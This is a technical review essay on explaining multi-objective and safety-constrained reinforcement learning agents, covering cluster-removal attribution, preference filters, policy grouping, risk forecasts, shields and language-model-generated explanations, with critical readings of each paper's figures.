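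The team first sets the weights, for instance to 0.5 and 0.5, and records 25 runs of up to 500 steps. The agent acts at random 5% of the time to add variety. The team then cuts the runs into slightly overlapping pieces of 20 steps. The agent's network converts each piece into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups pieces with similar lists, so each cluster should contain roughly one kind of behaviour.

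Next comes the training. A smaller network learns from all the pieces and acts as a stand-in for the agent. Further networks learn from the same pieces with one cluster missing. For each objective i and missing cluster c, the team calculates the relative loss of return:

$$\Delta R^i=\frac{R^i_{\text{all}}-R^i_{\text{without }c}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}$$

A positive value means that the agent does worse on that objective when the cluster is missing. If it does worse on both objectives, the network may have had too little good data to learn from. The team therefore looks for changes in opposite directions, and scores each cluster's influence on the trade-off as |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR²|. They repeat the procedure with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and again with the weights swapped.

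The clearest results came from HalfCheetah with equal weights. The last column here adds half of each return:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 | 1,955 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | 2,100 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | 2,105 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | 1,816 |

Removing cluster 0 raised speed by 34% and lowered energy saving by 15%. Typical pieces from cluster 0 showed small, slow hops, while those from the other two clusters showed longer, faster strides. The paper's discussion attributes the speed to cluster 0, but its table and pictures both show the opposite. Without the hops, the robot performed almost like the stand-in trained for a speed weight of 0.75, which scored 2,423 for speed and 1,718 for energy saving, so removing one behaviour had much the same effect as changing the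 priorities.

The paper's introduction gives the example of long leaps, which gain speed but use more energy and would therefore work against a user who puts energy first. The paper describes the runner's gaits only for equal weights, so it does not establish what effect leaping has when energy comes first. With an energy weight of 0.75, removing any one cluster changed energy saving by less than 1%, while speed fell by up to 16%. With a speed weight of 0.75, no removal changed either return by more than 5%.

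In the Ant results, the trade-off score misses behaviour that matters about equally to both objectives, because the losses cancel. With equal weights, removing a cluster of fast diagonal movement reduced the robot's distance by 14% along one axis and 13% along the other, but the score was only 0.004. With a weight of 0.75 on the second axis, removing a cluster of movement mostly along that axis cut the distance there by 61%, and the score was 0.418. Removing a cluster in which the robot stood still changed almost nothing.

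In Swimmer with equal weights, one removal cut speed by 68% and raised energy saving by 4%, which gave it a score of 0.363. HalfCheetah's hops have a higher published score, 0.488, but the HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights. With the weights included, the hops would score 0.244.

### Does removing a behaviour explain it?

In the HalfCheetah table, removing hopping raised the weighted total by 7%. If hopping served the robot's priorities, the total should have fallen, so the table doesn't support the explanation that the robot hops to save energy, which counts for half of the total. Removing cluster 1 also raised the total, by nearly 8%, even though that cluster contained longer strides.

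A simpler explanation may be that a decision transformer reproduces the kind of behaviour in its data, and removing slow hops from the data leaves a larger share of faster movement. The robot would then speed up no matter why the original agent hopped, even if the cause was a flaw in its training.

The delivery drone shows the same difficulty. Suppose engineers delete every detour from its records and train a new drone on the rest. The new drone flies through gaps, arrives sooner and has more collisions. The engineers can conclude that detours make the drone safer but slow its progress. However, they would get the same result if the original drone had taken detours only to keep a good radio signal. Deleting the detours shows what effect they have, which is useful, but not which objective led the drone to choose them.

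The stand-in also scores differently from the agent it represents. With an energy weight of 0.75, the original Swimmer agent scored 51 for speed and its stand-in 70. That difference of 36% is larger than the effect of removing any cluster in that setting, which was at most 28%. According to the paper, the imitation may shift behaviour, and the results depend on how one encodes and clusters the pieces. The paper also gives only one return for each network, not the spread over repeated training, so readers can't tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

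*TREX* adapts a method that Deshmukh and colleagues published in 2023 for agents with one objective. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. They found clusters with a clear meaning, such as "falling into lava", in a small grid world. They found none in HalfCheetah, and their results did not support the original claim that removing a cluster lowers the agent's expected return. They had to write the HalfCheetah code from scratch, so the difference may come from implementation details. The visible gaits in *TREX* improve on this result, and its use of short segments probably helps. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) also attributes actions to short segments, because a long run may mix several behaviours.

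A better test of the reason would keep the behaviour in the data and change its reward. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a simulated car. The car's agent stores its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each pairing of a simplified situation with an action, so the researchers can replay its training log exactly, with chosen changes. They replayed it once without the car's "bad experiences", such as leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian, and once with those experiences but without their penalties.

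The two changes can have very different effects. In a training stage with a pedestrian, the full agent reached its goal from 34 of 40 starting positions. Without the bad experiences, it reached the goal from 32, but with those experiences and no penalties, it did so from only 10. An action the agent has never tried keeps its earlier value, while one it has tried without a penalty can come to look attractive. On the hardest task, a 232-metre loop with a parked car and a pedestrian, the full agent succeeded from 33 starting positions, and neither altered version succeeded from any.

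In one decision, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, which it rated 6.14 lower. The table below gives the lead of braking in each replay:

| Replay | Lead of "brake and steer left" |
|---|---:|
| Full log | 6.14 |
| One drive off the road kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
| The same drive removed entirely | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the difference between the first and last rows. The remaining 1.97 comes from the drive's ordinary reward and from the drive ending the episode. This comes much closer to giving a reason than a deletion alone would, because it separates going off the road from being penalised for it.

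The approach has strict limits. Replaying a fixed log cannot reproduce the different roads a car would have explored if it had been trained without a penalty. On the hardest task, many of the agent's choices were close to ties, so small edits could easily overturn them. An exact replay also needs a table of Q-values, so researchers would have to estimate the effects for a neural network. A comparable test on the running robot would keep the hops in the data, change the energy reward attached to them, and retrain the agent itself.

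### Different priorities or different skill

An engineer can train two agents with different objective weights and compare them, but not every difference will come from those weights. Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, separately trained two networks to control a simulated swimmer, and the networks ended up with very different parameters. The researchers then briefly trained the first network further under the second network's objective weights. Its parameters changed only a little, but its returns moved close to those of the second network. A briefly retrained copy therefore probably gives a cleaner comparison than an agent trained from scratch, although similar parameters do not guarantee similar behaviour everywhere.

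One of the agents may also just be worse. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues proposed a filter for this in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They let one agent drive until the other would act differently. From that point they run each agent separately for up to ten steps, and count the disagreement as one of preference only if three conditions hold:

1. Both agents strongly favour their own action. The team converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and the average of the two highest shares must exceed 0.8.
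2. Both agents rate the starting situation about equally, with values on a scale from 0 to 1 that differ by less than 0.1.
3. After the separate runs, each agent rates its own new situation about as highly as the other rates its own, again to within 0.1.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied by its own measure, the filter treats the disagreement as a difference in ability.

The test was a simulated car that has to merge into a lane beside another vehicle. A cautious baseline agent, trained with no weight on progress, slowed down and merged behind the vehicle. The researchers trained further agents with progress weights from 1 to 4 and compared each with the baseline:

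| Progress weight | All disagreements | Preference disagreements |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The agent with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other vehicle. The rest sped up and merged in front, so the behaviour switched at a weight between 1 and 2. This switch is similar to the drone's, but it was found by retraining agents with different weights. The filter's counts are consistent with it. Two agents with identical weights disagreed about 2,000 to 3,000 times, as did a competent agent and a barely trained one, but the filter rejected all of these disagreements.

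That is a good result for a small test, with one pair of agents for each comparison and weight. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the filter could still be wrong about some pairs. For example, two drones with the same weights might have two equally good routes available, but each has learned to fly only one. Both would count as confident and satisfied, so the filter would report a difference in preference when the drones differ only in what they have learned.

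The text it produces is also hard to use. For each feature of the situation, a statistical test checks whether its value tends to end up different for the two agents, and a template lists the results. The cautious agent "prefers states with x smaller, y smaller, h smaller, v smaller, u larger". A reader who knows that v is speed and y is distance along the road can gather that this agent drives more slowly and stays further back. The sentence leaves out that the agent merges behind the other car, which is what a passenger would notice.

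### Summarising a whole set of policies

Comparing every pair of policies becomes impractical when there are dozens. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) sort the policies into groups, so that a person can choose a group first. Grouping them by returns alone could put policies that behave differently in the same group. Mone and colleagues' submarines, for example, had similar returns but headed for opposite sides of the map.

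They therefore describe each policy in two ways. The first is its list of expected returns. For the second, they run the policy 50 times and pick out the five situations in which the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest Q-value. (If the delivery drone had only two actions at the gap, that difference would be 2.) Each description gives a distance between any two policies.

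A good grouping puts similar policies together and keeps different ones apart. The team measures this with the silhouette index. For each policy, a is its average distance to the others in its group, b is its average distance to the nearest other group, and the index is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all policies. Every grouping gets one silhouette index for returns and one for behaviour. An algorithm called PAN repeatedly merges, splits and recombines groups, and keeps the groupings that offer the best compromises between the two indices. The user then decides how much weight to give to each, so the summary of a trade-off involves a trade-off of its own.

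The researchers compared PAN with a standard method that groups by returns or by behaviour, but not both. They scored each method's collection of groupings by hypervolume:

| Environment | PAN | Standard method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

PAN did clearly better only in lunar lander. In the paper's text, the fourth environment is a different one, mountain car. These figures measure how cohesive the groups are, and a person might still find the groups hard to interpret.

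In the highway environment, a car earns rewards for speed, for keeping to the right and for avoiding collisions. Training with many different weights on these rewards yielded 12 Pareto-optimal policies. All of them avoided collisions well, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping right. Grouping the policies by returns and grouping them by behaviour gave groups that mostly overlapped only about as much as expected by chance.

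Three of the 12 policies were fast and had similar returns, so the returns alone gave no reason to prefer one over another. In videos of their most important moments, two overtook quickly and flexibly. The third stayed far behind the car in front and overtook very cautiously, which Osika and colleagues think could be dangerous on a real road.

PAN's compromise grouping did not separate the three fast policies either. It moved two other policies, which made one group more inclined to overtake than another. Osika and colleagues consider the fast group acceptable because it remains fairly uniform on both measures. They also suggest showing non-technical users only one representative policy from each group, but a user who saw one of the two flexible drivers would not learn about the cautious one.

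The description of behaviour may be part of the problem. It records the situations in which a choice mattered but not the action the policy took, so two policies that reach the same five situations but act differently in each would look identical. The distance measure also compares the situations in order, the first with the first and so on, so two policies with the same five situations in a different order would look far apart. Recording the actions and matching the situations before comparing them might separate the cautious driver from the other two.

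## Explaining actions by their risk

An agent trained on a weighted sum will accept any risk of collision in return for a large enough gain in speed. Many engineers do not want that trade-off, so they take safety out of the sum. The agent then maximizes a task reward subject to a separate limit on harm.

The delivery drone could work this way. Without the collision row, its table gives a total of 8 for the gap and 5 for the detour. The chance of a collision is 6% in the gap and 1% on the detour, so if the operator sets a limit of 5%, the drone takes the detour, as it did under the weighted sum. But the detour needs a different explanation in each case, because the two designs respond differently to changes. If the gap saved another 3 minutes, only the weighted-sum drone would fly through it. If the gap's risk instead fell to 4.9%, the drone with the limit would fly through it, while the weighted-sum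 drone would still prefer the detour, by 4 to 3.1.

### Two forecasts for each action

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, explain simulated agents that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. After an agent has finished learning, they train two further networks. One forecasts the discounted task reward, Q_task. The other forecasts the discounted cost of breaking a safety rule:

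$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c_t+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,c_{t+1}+\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{2}\,c_{t+2}+\cdots \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\; a_t=a\right]$$

Here c is the cost at each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a separate discount factor. The networks learn from recorded steps, so the method works on any fixed policy. (The printed training formula for Q_risk leaves out both the cost and the discount factor. This must be a slip, because a network could satisfy it by forecasting zero everywhere.)

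The explanation of a single decision consists of these two numbers. Like CrystalBox's forecasts, they come from networks trained after the agent, and Q_risk may have played no role in the agent's choice, even though the two numbers resemble a reward decomposed into two parts.

Because Q_risk is discounted, it doesn't estimate a probability, although the paper describes it that way. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps scores about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of an immediate collision.

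### A graph of the whole policy

For a global explanation, Shefin and colleagues extend CAPS, a method some of them published in 2022. CAPS records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, groups similar states, and labels each group in English using terms the user supplies. It then draws a graph with a node for each group. Arrows show the agent's actions and how likely each is to lead to another group.

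xSRL adds the average Q_task and Q_risk to each node. Some agents also have a separate safety policy that can take over from the task policy. For these, xSRL labels each arrow "task decision" or "safety decision", according to which policy made most of the choices in that group.

Averages can hide the states that matter most. If nine states in a group have a risk of 0.02 and a tenth has a risk of 0.9, the node shows the average, 0.108. Similarly, an arrow can be labeled "task decision" even when the safety policy made 45% of the choices.

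To measure fidelity, the team ran five agents for about 2,000 steps and compared their behaviour with the graphs. SAC is the original agent, named after its training algorithm. AdvExRL and RRL-MF each add a safety policy to SAC, while SQRL learns the task and safety together. In the attack, another program replaces some of the agent's actions with harmful ones.

| Agent | Actions matched | Error in Q_task | Error in Q_risk | Correct policy named |
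|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC, undisturbed | 63.4% | 30.4% | 44.5% | – |
| SAC, under attack | 42.8% | 39.2% | 43.1% | – |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 25.6% | 62.8% | – |
| SAC with AdvExRL | 34.25% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 59.2% |
| SAC with RRL-MF | 31.7% | 27.4% | 48.4% | 94.7% |

The graph predicted the undisturbed agent's action nearly two-thirds of the time, but only about a third of the time for the three safer agents, the ones somebody might want to deploy. The paper's introduction gives the risk error as less than 33.5%, which is true only with AdvExRL. The 94.7% for RRL-MF is also less impressive than it looks, because the task policy made most of that agent's choices and a graph with "task decision" on every arrow would have scored well too.

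The paper does not make entirely clear what the two errors measure. It compares xSRL's values with those "produced by the agent's policy". If the policy's values are the networks' forecasts at individual steps, the errors measure how much detail the averaging loses, and the forecasts themselves could be further from the truth.

### What 270 people made of it

Shefin and colleagues tested the explanations on 270 students and online participants, in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations for one of the three safety methods. Everyone watched videos of the agent succeeding undisturbed, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with the safety method in place. They then answered questions about what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. These are the shares of correct answers:

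| Explanation | Agent without protection | Agent with protection |
|---|---:|---:|
| The two values at the riskiest states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Each percentage is based on 270 answers, three from each of 90 people. xSRL beat the plain graph by 10 answers for the protected agents and tied with it for the unprotected ones. A gap of 10 in 270 could easily be due to chance, though the team considers its hypothesis confirmed. The plain graph beat the two values by 33 answers for the unprotected agents, which is less likely to be due to chance.

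Even the 73.7% figure is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by safety method gives 80%, 40.2% and 73.3% for the plain graph, which average 64.5%. The 40.2% is probably a misprint, since no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives that percentage.

Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. On average, 70% chose correctly with the two values, 84% with the plain graph and 81% with xSRL, where guessing would give 50%. Adding risk values to the graph did not help with the question they seem best suited to answer. The researchers suggest that both graphs let people see whether the agent reached its goal. No group went without an explanation, so it is unclear from the study how much people had already learned from the videos.

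### Finding and repairing unsafe behaviour

The team also uses the graph to look for weaknesses. They select the groups of states with a high Q_risk and run the agent again. In some of those states, they replace its action with one from a policy trained to cause accidents. With half of the states under attack, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. (Safety here means the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely.)

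The repair adds a check before each action. If Q_risk exceeds a threshold, the safety policy chooses the action instead of the task policy. The task policy needs no retraining. With AdvExRL as the safety policy, the attacks had little effect on either safety or success.

This is better evidence for the repair than for the diagnosis. A policy trained to cause accidents would probably do damage in many states, and the main results don't compare this attack with one on randomly chosen states. The repair also relies on the same Q_risk as the explanation, so where the network underestimates a danger, the operator sees a risk estimate that is too low and the check fails to intervene.

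### Shields

The check is a simple form of shield, a separate program that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if necessary. Reward alone is a poor guide to whether an agent needs a shield. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

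Engineers usually calculate a shield from a model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain shields of this kind. They define the risk of an action as the chance of breaking the safety rule within the next h steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}\,\text{risk}(s',a',h-1)$$

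P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a state that already breaks the rule has a risk of 1. The user sets a limit ε, and every state then belongs to one of four categories:

| Category | Risk of the actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the limit | Everything |
| Critical | Some above the limit | The actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | All above the limit | The least risky action |
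| Unsafe | Rule already broken | Nothing |

This risk is what remains if the agent acts as cautiously as possible after the action, whereas Q_risk is the risk if it continues with its own policy. Suppose the delivery drone could enter the gap, notice a gust and back out, but its policy never backs out. A shield might rate entering the gap at 1%, while Q_risk (without discounting) would be 6%, and both figures could be correct.

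### An agent approaches an object

A shield is normally a lookup table with an entry for every state, which nobody can read. Rieder and colleagues turn it into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. In their example, an agent is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and an operator asks why the agent may not keep its speed. The answer has three levels:

| Question | Answer |
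|---|---|
| Why is this state risky? | The object is between 3 and 10 metres away, so the state is critical. |
| Why is keeping speed too risky? | The object is less than 5 metres away, so only braking is safe. |
| What could follow? | The agent would move to position 5. Even if it then braked, it would reach the object within two more steps. |

The middle answer also gives the operator the condition that would have changed the decision. If the object were more than 5 metres away, the shield would let the agent keep its speed. The last answer is consistent with the first, since an agent at position 5 is only 2 metres from the object, inside the critical range that begins at 3 metres.

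The program builds the tree for the first level in advance and the others on request. For the third level, it takes the blocked action, follows it with the least risky action at every later step, and lists the most probable sequences that end in an accident until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. In one example, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake, the probabilities of the listed sequences total 0.08 against a limit of 0.075. Because the program stops once it passes the limit, 0.08 is only a lower bound on the action's risk, though a reader could easily take it for the risk itself. The third level also covers only blocked actions, so the operator does not see how braking would turn out.

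### How large the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the size of the trees. On random frozen lakes of up to 50 by 50 squares, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the lookup tables. They grew when holes covered 20% of the lake, because neighbouring holes make it harder to separate critical states from dangerous ones. The team also tested a car that has to keep 20 metres from other vehicles and an aircraft that has to stay near a centre line while taxiing:

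| Task | Entries in table | Nodes in one tree for the shield | Nodes, level 1 | Nodes, level 2 (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing (two versions) | 1,105 / 1,107 | 39 / 37 | 21 / 33 | 6 / 5 |

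Most of the reduction in size comes from using a tree. With three lanes and a fixed speed, a single tree reduces 8,355 entries to 18 nodes, and splitting the explanation into levels makes it hardly any smaller. The levels help most when the car can change its speed. Even then, the trees for two lanes average 33 nodes, and one has 81.

Keeping the trees small also requires the user to supply helpful quantities, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues acknowledge that more such quantities would shrink the largest highway tree drastically, but that choosing them requires detailed knowledge of the task. The node counts probably exaggerate the effort of reading a tree, since a reader follows only one path through it. But they do not measure whether anyone understands the answer, and Rieder and colleagues did not test the trees on people.

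### Why did it brake?

Suppose an agent explained by xSRL and an agent with a shield both brake 4 metres from an object. For the first agent, the operator sees a low Q_risk for braking and could calculate a higher one for keeping speed. If collisions reduced the agent's reward during training, its policy may well have learned to brake because of the risk. But the two numbers would be the same if it had braked for another reason, such as an upcoming turn.

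The shielded agent braked because the shield had removed every alternative. It would have braked even if its policy had rated keeping speed far higher. The reason lies outside the policy, so attribution scores and reward charts for the network would not show it. Citing the shield's rule is also more reliable than inferring a reason from Q_risk, because the shield applied that rule.

This explanation doesn't show whether the shield changed the agent's action. With a post-shield, engineers can record the action that the policy proposed. If the policy had already proposed braking, the shield changed nothing. With a pre-shield, they could run the network without the list of allowed actions to see what it would have chosen. However, a network trained behind a shield has never tried the blocked actions in such states, so its ratings of them are unreliable.

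At 6 metres, the shield allows the agent to brake or keep its speed. If the agent brakes, the shield can explain only why other actions were unavailable. The policy chooses between the two allowed actions, and a reward difference chart could compare them.

xSRL's repaired agents also mix the two kinds of reason. A "safety decision" means that the check replaced the policy's action, and a "task decision" means that the policy's own choice stood. These labels answer the operator's question directly when they are right, which for AdvExRL was 59.2% of the time.

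### The cost of caution

Neither explanation shows the operator how much efficiency the agent gave up. For the delivery drone with a 5% risk limit, a shield's explanation would state that the gap's 6% risk is too high, but not that the detour reduces task value by 3 points or that a 6% limit would let the drone use the gap. The shield's model often lacks the information needed for a fuller explanation. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, engineers can shrink the model by removing whatever is irrelevant to safety, which may include the drone's destination.

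xSRL could supply the missing figure, since Q_task can rate both the gap and the detour. But its explanations show the values only for the agent's own actions. For a repaired agent, Q_task may also be too optimistic about the gap, because it assumes that the task policy will stay in control for the rest of the flight.

A strict limit on risk can substantially reduce an agent's reward. The review article describes a simulated drone that delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a shield that limited the risk to 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way around. The 3% and 5% limits led to faster learning and a higher reward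 than either the zero limit or no shield. An operator who asked why the zero-limit drone took the long route would learn that the path between the buildings was unsafe, but not how much more reward the drone could have earned by accepting a small risk.

### Risk that adds up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole flight. If the delivery drone meets ten gaps in a row, each with a 4% risk of collision and a safe way round, a limit of 5% lets it fly through all of them. Its total risk is then 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. This happens because the shield calculates the risk of each gap as if the drone would always take the safest action afterwards.

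*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any cap on total risk strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a small environment in which no shield can both enforce the cap and leave alone every policy that respects it. For example, suppose wind carries a drone to a left or a right gap with equal probability. Flying through either gap carries a 10% risk of collision, flying around them carries none, and the cap is 5%. A policy that flies through only one of the gaps has a total risk of 5% and respects the cap, while a policy that flies through both has a total risk of 10%. When the drone is at the left gap, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the right one. If the shield allows flight through both gaps, a policy that uses both will exceed the cap, and if it blocks either gap, it interferes with an acceptable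 policy that uses only that one.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that take the agent's history into account and guarantee that total risk stays within the cap. In one drone-delivery task with a cap of 20%, a shield that permits only the safest actions allowed 20.7% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. A shield with a limit for each action allowed all of them, but total risk reached 24%. One of the new shields allowed 65.6% and kept total risk at 20%.

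Such a shield is harder to explain because it can allow an action on one flight and block it in the same state on another flight where the drone took more risk on the way. Rieder and colleagues' trees use only the current state, so they cannot show that reason. In the example with the two gaps, an accurate answer to "why is the left gap closed?" would have to mention the right gap, which the drone never reached.

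### When the risk itself is wrong

Q_risk is a learned forecast, and a competent agent has few accidents to learn from. A shield calculates risk exactly, but only for the model. Rieder and colleagues' trees classify every state in the model correctly, yet their shielded car crashed a few times during training on the three-lane road with variable speed, even though the limit was zero. The team attributes the crashes to inaccuracies in the model. If so, the shield must have allowed at least one action it wrongly rated as risk-free, and the trees would have repeated the error.

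Faulty perception has the same effect. If the agent at position 3 perceives the object at position 12 when it is actually at 7, the distance appears to be 9 metres. The shield would allow the agent to keep its speed and the tree would show a clear reason, even though the agent would be about to hit the object.

People can at least check a written model against what they know. An engineer who reads that the agent would reach the object within two steps, even while braking, may know that the real brakes are better or worse than that. If a Q_risk of 0.1 is wrong, the engineer cannot tell from the number alone and would have to compare many forecasts with what happened afterwards.

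When no reliable model exists, a shield can use a learned one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that continuously updates the shield from the agent's new experience. To collect that experience, the agent sometimes has to try actions that the current shield would block, which reduces safety. Engineers would also have to rebuild any explanatory trees after each update, and the reason for blocking an action could change even if the agent's policy stayed the same.

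## Language models that write the explanation

The delivery robot's sentences and the quadrotor's phrases both come from fixed templates. A template covers only the cases its designer foresaw, and the operator still has to know which kind of explanation to ask for. Researchers now use large language models to choose a method that suits the question and to put its result into words. In most of these systems, the language model has no access to the agent's internals. It receives the output of a separate tool, such as attribution scores or a reward chart, so its text can be no better than that output and may well be worse.

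### Five roles and four tanks

A team from Seoul National University and Purdue University built *TalkToAgent* in 2025 and tried it on an agent that controls the water in four tanks. Two pumps supply the tanks, and the upper two drain into the lower two. Every 20 seconds the agent sets the voltage of each pump, aiming to hold each lower tank at a target level. Each pump feeds more than one tank, so correcting one level disturbs the other. The reward at each step is

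$$r_t=-\left[100\,e_1^2+100\,e_2^2+\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are the distances of the levels in the two lower tanks from their targets, and u is the pair of voltages, all on a normalized scale. The agent therefore has three objectives (tank 1, tank 2 and steady pumps), and the two tanks have equal weight.

Five copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1, work on each question under different instructions:

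| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Picks the explanation tool and fills in details such as the time |
| Coder | Writes program code when a tool needs it |
| Evaluator | Checks whether that code does what the user asked |
| Debugger | Reads error messages and advises the coder on a fix |
| Explainer | Describes the resulting charts in words |

If someone asks which input mattered most at a given moment, the coordinator calls DeepSHAP, the fast approximation to Shapley values that He and colleagues used for their quadrotor. It calls a reward chart for questions about the agent's aims and a simulation for "what if" or "why not" questions. If no tool fits, it returns an error. All the tools explain single decisions or short stretches of behaviour, and the team left explaining whole policies for later.

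The explainer receives the chart and descriptions of the tool and the tank system, with instructions to relate the result to how the water flows and to keep the answer short. In one example, it wrote that 4,020 seconds into a run, the error in tank 2 had contributed +5.8 to the command for pump 1, and the error in tank 1 had contributed −1.35 to the command for pump 2. The user gets this text with the chart.

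### From reward code to a chart

The tank agent learned from the total reward, so it has no separate forecast for each objective. *TalkToAgent* works around this by giving the coder the program code of the reward function. The coder rewrites the function so that it returns each term separately, with a short name for each. The tool then runs the agent forward in a simulator and records every term at every step. This splits the Q-value in two ways at once:

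$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}\;\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{c,i}\;\big|\;s,a\big]$$

C is the set of objectives, and r_{c,i} is the reward for objective c that arrives i steps after the agent takes action a in state s. The inner sum adds up one objective's rewards over time, and the outer sum adds these totals across objectives. A chart of the separate terms can show which objective each reward belongs to and when it arrives. The method needs a simulator but doesn't require retraining the agent.

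At 4,000 seconds, someone asked what the agent was trying to achieve in the long run. Right after the action, the chart showed a large penalty for tank 2, and later the penalties for both tanks shrank. According to the generated answer, the agent "sacrifices some control effort" to correct tank 2 quickly, which reflects a priority for tank 2. The chart does not establish that. Both tanks have the same weight in the reward, and a large penalty for tank 2 shows only that its level was far from the target. To find out whether the agent neglected tank 1 for the sake of tank 2, one would have to compare its action with another. (The long run is also quite short here. With a discount factor of 0.9 for every 20 seconds, a penalty 200 seconds away counts for 35% of its size.)

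### Three kinds of "what if"

Earlier methods mostly answered "what if" questions by changing the action at a single step. *TalkToAgent* can hold an alternative action for longer before returning control to the agent. For example, it can fix pump 1 at 2.5 volts from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds.

Operators also ask for a different style of control, such as "more conservative". The coordinator translates such words into a number α, and the tool reshapes the agent's recorded commands:

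$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\,\big(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose the agent raised a voltage from 4 to 6 and kept it there. With α = 0.3, the new voltage rises to 4.6 and then 5.02. With α = 1.5, an "aggressive" setting, it overshoots to 7 and falls back to 5.5. For "opposite" behaviour, a second formula measures every change from the starting voltage and reverses it, so with α = −1 the voltage drops to 2. These are edited versions of the agent's commands from the original run. A cautious agent would encounter different water levels and respond to them, so the simulation shows the effect of smoother commands, not what an agent with cautious priorities would do.

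In the remaining kind of request, the user asks to replace the whole controller for a while. For example, a user might ask for an on-off rule that sets a pump to 8 volts when a tank's error is below zero and to 1 volt otherwise. The coder writes the rule as a program, and the tool simulates it and compares the levels and rewards with the agent's. This is the riskiest kind of request, because the coder can write a program that runs without errors but follows a different rule than the one requested.

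### What the team measured

The team wrote 90 test questions and had the coordinator sort them ten times. GPT-4.1 picked the right type of tool for 97.5% of them with a few worked examples in its instructions, and for 96.6% without. (The paper's introduction gives a single figure, 96.7%.) GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model tested, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests about style, such as "keep the same action", which another "what if" tool could also have handled. GPT-4.1 filled in the details, including values of α, without error. These are good results for understanding questions, at least ones the developers worded themselves, but they don't measure whether the answers were right.

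For replacement controllers, the team tried ten requests in seven trials and allowed up to ten attempts at each. A request failed if no attempt produced a valid program. The debugger reduced both the number of failures and the average number of attempts. The paper plots these counts but doesn't state failure rates in its text. Without the debugger, the coder often failed to get past the same error. The evaluator checks whether a program that runs also does what the user wanted, so each success depends partly on one language model's assessment of another's output.

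The claim that the explanations are "accurate and intuitive" rests on the developers' own reading of sample charts and texts, with no operators taking part. One of their examples suggests that outside readers would have been useful. When a target changes, a tank's level sometimes moves the wrong way at first, and a user asked why the agent did not reverse its control to prevent this in tank 1. The developers concluded from the charts that the reversal helped tank 1 at once but made the same problem worse in tank 2. A generated answer in the paper's supplement states that both tanks strayed further from their targets, but omits the initial improvement in tank 1 that the user had asked about.

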